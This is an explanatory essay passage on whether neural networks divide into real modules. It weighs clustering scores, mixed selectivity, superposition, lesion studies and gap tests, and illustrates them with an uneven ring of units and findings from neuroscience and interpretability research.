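Louvain puts every unit in exactly one group. This suits a network whose units come in distinct types. If the units vary gradually, or if each contributes to several jobs, Louvain still returns a partition, but we can learn little about the network from the boundaries between groups.

### Stable modules without a boundary

The earlier rings of units had several equally good partitions, so new data would often have moved the cuts. A slightly uneven ring hides this problem. Suppose 12 units each respond most strongly to one direction around a circle. Neighbouring directions are 29° apart, except that every fourth gap is 33°. As before, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their directions, with negative values set to zero.

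The best partition cuts at the 33° gaps to give three modules of four units, with a Q of 0.344. Shifting all the cuts by one unit lowers Q to 0.317, and shifting them by two lowers it to 0.306. With 10,000 independent samples, errors in the correlations would be about 0.01 or less, too small to change which partition has the highest Q. Two halves of the data would therefore give identical partitions, with an adjusted Rand index of 1, and the modules would easily pass a permutation test on held-out data.

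Yet the two units on either side of a boundary between modules correlate at 0.84, almost as strongly as neighbours in the same module (0.87). Units at opposite ends of one module correlate at only 0.05. The three modules are stable, but they do not correspond to three distinct kinds of unit. Uneven inputs or random starting weights could easily produce irregularities of this size in a real network.

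### Units with several jobs

In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of task variables, such as the position of a stimulus and the current rule. Trained networks can develop mixed selectivity even when training doesn't reward it. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks that keep several running totals at once. Each unit came to encode several totals, because such solutions are much more likely than ones in which each unit encodes a single total when the inputs and outputs have no structure.

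A network can keep functions separate without having separate groups of units, even when individual units respond to several variables. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes brain recordings by Bayones and colleagues in which category information and timing information occupied distinct patterns of activity across the population, but the individual neurons formed a continuous distribution with no clear clusters. A later stage can read either pattern by weighting the same neurons differently.

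Whether groups appear can also depend on how much of the system researchers analyse together. The Transmitter's *most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that responses within most regions of the mouse cortex formed an "undefined blob", except in the primary sensory areas. Clusters emerged when researchers compared neurons from different regions. By analogy, a partition of all the units in an artificial network might mostly recover its layers, while the units within each layer vary continuously. Partitioning each layer separately would test this.

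Group membership can also change with the task, as in Tanner and colleagues' two-task network. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* reports that neurons in the brain change what they respond to even within an assembly, a set of neurons that are active together. It also notes that correlated neurons in simulated random networks have similar coding properties, so similarity alone is not evidence of specialised design.

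Some units appear to respond to a mixture of variables only because researchers did not measure the variable that drives them. Suppose a unit responds only to an animal's speed, and the animal runs faster in certain places and directions. Researchers who recorded place and direction but not speed would conclude that the unit responds to both. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that this spurious mixed selectivity can arise because energy-efficient networks may represent variables in separate units even when the variables are statistically related.

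### Are neurons less mixed than researchers thought?

The corresponding idea in interpretability research is superposition. According to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), a population of units is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is then a pattern spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like this, assigning each one to a single module would be a mistake.

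In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers have misread the main examples of superposition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, so a neuron can have a positive job and a negative one.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the exact share depends on what counts as one job.

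On this account, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses grew out of its original role. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This makes neurons easier to understand, but it fits a continuum at least as well as separate groups, because each role blends into neighbouring ones.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Changing a fact usually required changing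 many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Other work also supports studying neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some had mixed roles.

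In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended this test to 23 open models. With the same 2.9% allowance, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest. So even if each neuron has a clear function, an analyst still has many neurons to organise.

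These findings remove one obstacle to assigning each unit to exactly one group. They don't show that groups exist, because each unit in the ring also has a single function, responding to its own direction, yet the ring doesn't divide into separate groups.

### The case for groups

In 1962, Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect groups. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out within a room in hours, while differences between rooms last for days. Over a short time, an observer can study each room almost on its own, and after that needs only its average temperature. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. The uneven ring is not, because links across a cut are almost as strong as the links beside it.

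Simon also argued that complex systems tend to evolve from stable subassemblies, much as a watchmaker who builds in stages loses less work after an interruption. This argument applies poorly to neural networks, because ordinary training adjusts all the weights together. Qian and colleagues found that mixed solutions can vastly outnumber modular ones.

*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* tested whether frontal neurons in mice form a continuum or a set of prototypes. It analysed 9,626 neurons from 73 mice, along with 10,420 from an independent dataset, and found diverse but repeatable response profiles. Repeatability alone doesn't show that the neurons form separate groups, since the ring's modules are repeatable too, but it rules out groups that depend on one animal or one recording.

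*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports four populations in trained recurrent networks: units active in both contexts of a task, units selective for positive evidence, units selective for negative evidence, and silent units. The study classified units by matching them to idealised templates. To show that the populations are separate types, it would also need to show that few units fall between the templates.

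### From clusterable weights to lesions

One line of research began with *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which grouped neurons by their weights and scored each partition by its n-cut. The n-cut is the sum, over all groups, of the weight of the links leaving a group divided by the total link weight of its members. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate.

Filan and colleagues used the same score to test whether tasks with separable parts produce more clusterable weights. They placed two narrow images side by side and trained networks either to recognise the class they shared or to add the classes of two different images. The networks trained to add, which had to handle the images separately, were more clusterable relative to shuffled copies of themselves, but their n-cuts were no lower. The method fixes the number of groups in advance, usually at 12, so it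 can't return a single group.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such groups do anything distinctive. They partitioned image networks by weights or by squared correlations of activity, and split any group that spanned several layers. They then disabled each group and compared the damage with that caused by disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

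The table gives their results for groups from activity across the whole network. The frequency score is about 0.98 if the groups being tested are no different from random ones, and it rises when unusually many of the groups being tested do severe damage. In the other columns, 1 means that the groups have the same average result as random groups.

| Network and images | Frequency of severe damage | Average damage | Average difference in damage between classes |
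|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A minority of groups mattered far more than random groups, but the typical group often didn't. The damage was no more specific to particular classes than random damage, and usually less. A group that detects edges, for instance, could be important for every class.

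Hod and colleagues found better evidence of specialisation when they designed images to activate a whole group. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, these images activated activity-based groups roughly twice as strongly as random groups. But this is partly because the method had grouped those neurons for responding to the same images. Groups based on weights, which don't have this advantage, did about as well as random groups or worse in that network, though slightly better in the two larger VGG networks.

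### Training for separate groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the share of squared weight that lies inside groups. When they divided a layer of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two groups, the best partition they found had only about 60% of the squared weight inside them, compared with 50% for a random division. They described the groups as highly enmeshed.

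They then chose four equal groups in advance and trained networks with an added penalty on connections between them. This removed most of the interaction between the groups, but they did not specialise more than arbitrary groups in ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 networks, disabling one group could leave the network unable to recognise a particular class, but the same happened in networks trained without the penalty. In a Gemma language model trained on chemistry questions, groups hardly specialised with or without the penalty. Selective damage is therefore weak evidence for modules unless disabling arbitrary groups of the same size fails to produce it. Tanner and colleagues did not include this control in their lesion experiments.

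The penalty did make the circuits for individual classes smaller. When Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that weren't needed to recognise each CIFAR-10 class, the remaining circuits were on average 61% larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty applied to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so it must have changed how the rest of the network worked. Separate groups may therefore make a network easier to analyse even if they don't match tasks that people recognise.

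### Different groups for inputs and effects

A network might also have more than one reasonable set of groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, analysed 249 small networks trained to recognise digits. They measured the similarity of two units in eight ways. Four "upstream" measures compared how inputs drive the units, and included the absolute correlation of their activity. Four "downstream" measures compared how the units affect the network's outputs or errors. For each measure, they searched for the partition with the highest Q.

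Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about the groups, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, whereas upstream measures came to agree only with training. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two families. Lange and colleagues caution that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, so networks trained on clearly separable tasks might give a different result.

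This matters for the usual procedure because activity correlations are an upstream measure, so they can't be expected to find units that work together on the output. Shilov and colleagues' comparison of active and influential neurons also suggests this. The "John" neuron is an example of the problem, since quite different inputs lead it to make the same contribution to the output.

Lange and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased Q more than any other setting they tested. They had expected it to reduce Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of groups barely changed, but units within a group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another. A high Q can therefore result from redundant units, so it doesn't show that the groups do different work.

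### How to decide

Some methods let a unit belong to several groups or divide its membership between them. They describe mixed units better than a partition does, but usually still return groups when the units form a continuum. Q is a poor guide to whether membership should be shared. Lange and colleagues mention cases where shared membership gave the highest Q, but their formula favours sharing for an irrelevant reason. It removes each unit's link to itself, yet the baseline still subtracts (k_i/2m)² for that link. Splitting a unit equally between two groups halves this subtraction. Without it, some all-or-nothing partition would always score at least as high as any shared one.

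A stochastic block model can return a single group. It assumes that the strength of a link depends only on which groups the two units belong to, plus random variation, and it applies a penalty for the information needed to specify more groups. In pure noise, extra groups usually improve the fit by less than this penalty. But rejecting a single group doesn't establish that the network has separate groups. In the uneven ring, splitting the units into three groups raises the log-likelihood by about 19, assuming normally distributed variation, while the penalty rises by at most about 17. The model therefore chooses three groups over one, but a ring was not among the options it compared.

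A more direct test is to look for gaps. For each unit, the researcher finds the unit with the most similar response profile and measures the angle between the two profiles. The researcher then compares these angles with those for random units drawn from a single continuous cloud with the same overall spread in each direction. If the units form separate groups, nearest neighbours should be closer together than in the cloud. The table compares the uneven ring with 12 units in three tight clusters, where neighbours within a cluster are 2° apart.

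| Measure | Uneven ring | Three tight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Three groups beat one in a block model | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest correlation inside a module | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Highest correlation across a boundary | 0.84 | 0 |
| Angle to nearest neighbour (random average 15°) | 29° | 2° |

The ring's units are farther from their nearest neighbours than random units would be, which is the opposite of clustering. However, near-copies of units, like those dropout produces, could pass this test for clustering, so passing it shows gaps in activity but doesn't show that groups of units do separate jobs. Surrogates that keep the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix allow a similar comparison.

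Resampling tests whether a task needs separate groups of units. The researcher fits a distribution without groups to the trained weights, draws a new network from it, and checks whether the new network can still do the task. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* compared a trained recurrent network with a resampled one and concluded that the trained population had non-random structure.

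Lesions can also test a boundary if the control group straddles it, combining half of one module with the most similar half of the next. If the boundary is real, removing this group should do less selective damage than removing either module, because half of each module remains. Random groups of equal size are not a sufficient control. Removing one module from the ring would impair responses to a whole range of directions, while removing four random units would usually leave close neighbours that could compensate. The module would therefore appear to be a distinct group, even though removing any four adjacent units would do similar damage.
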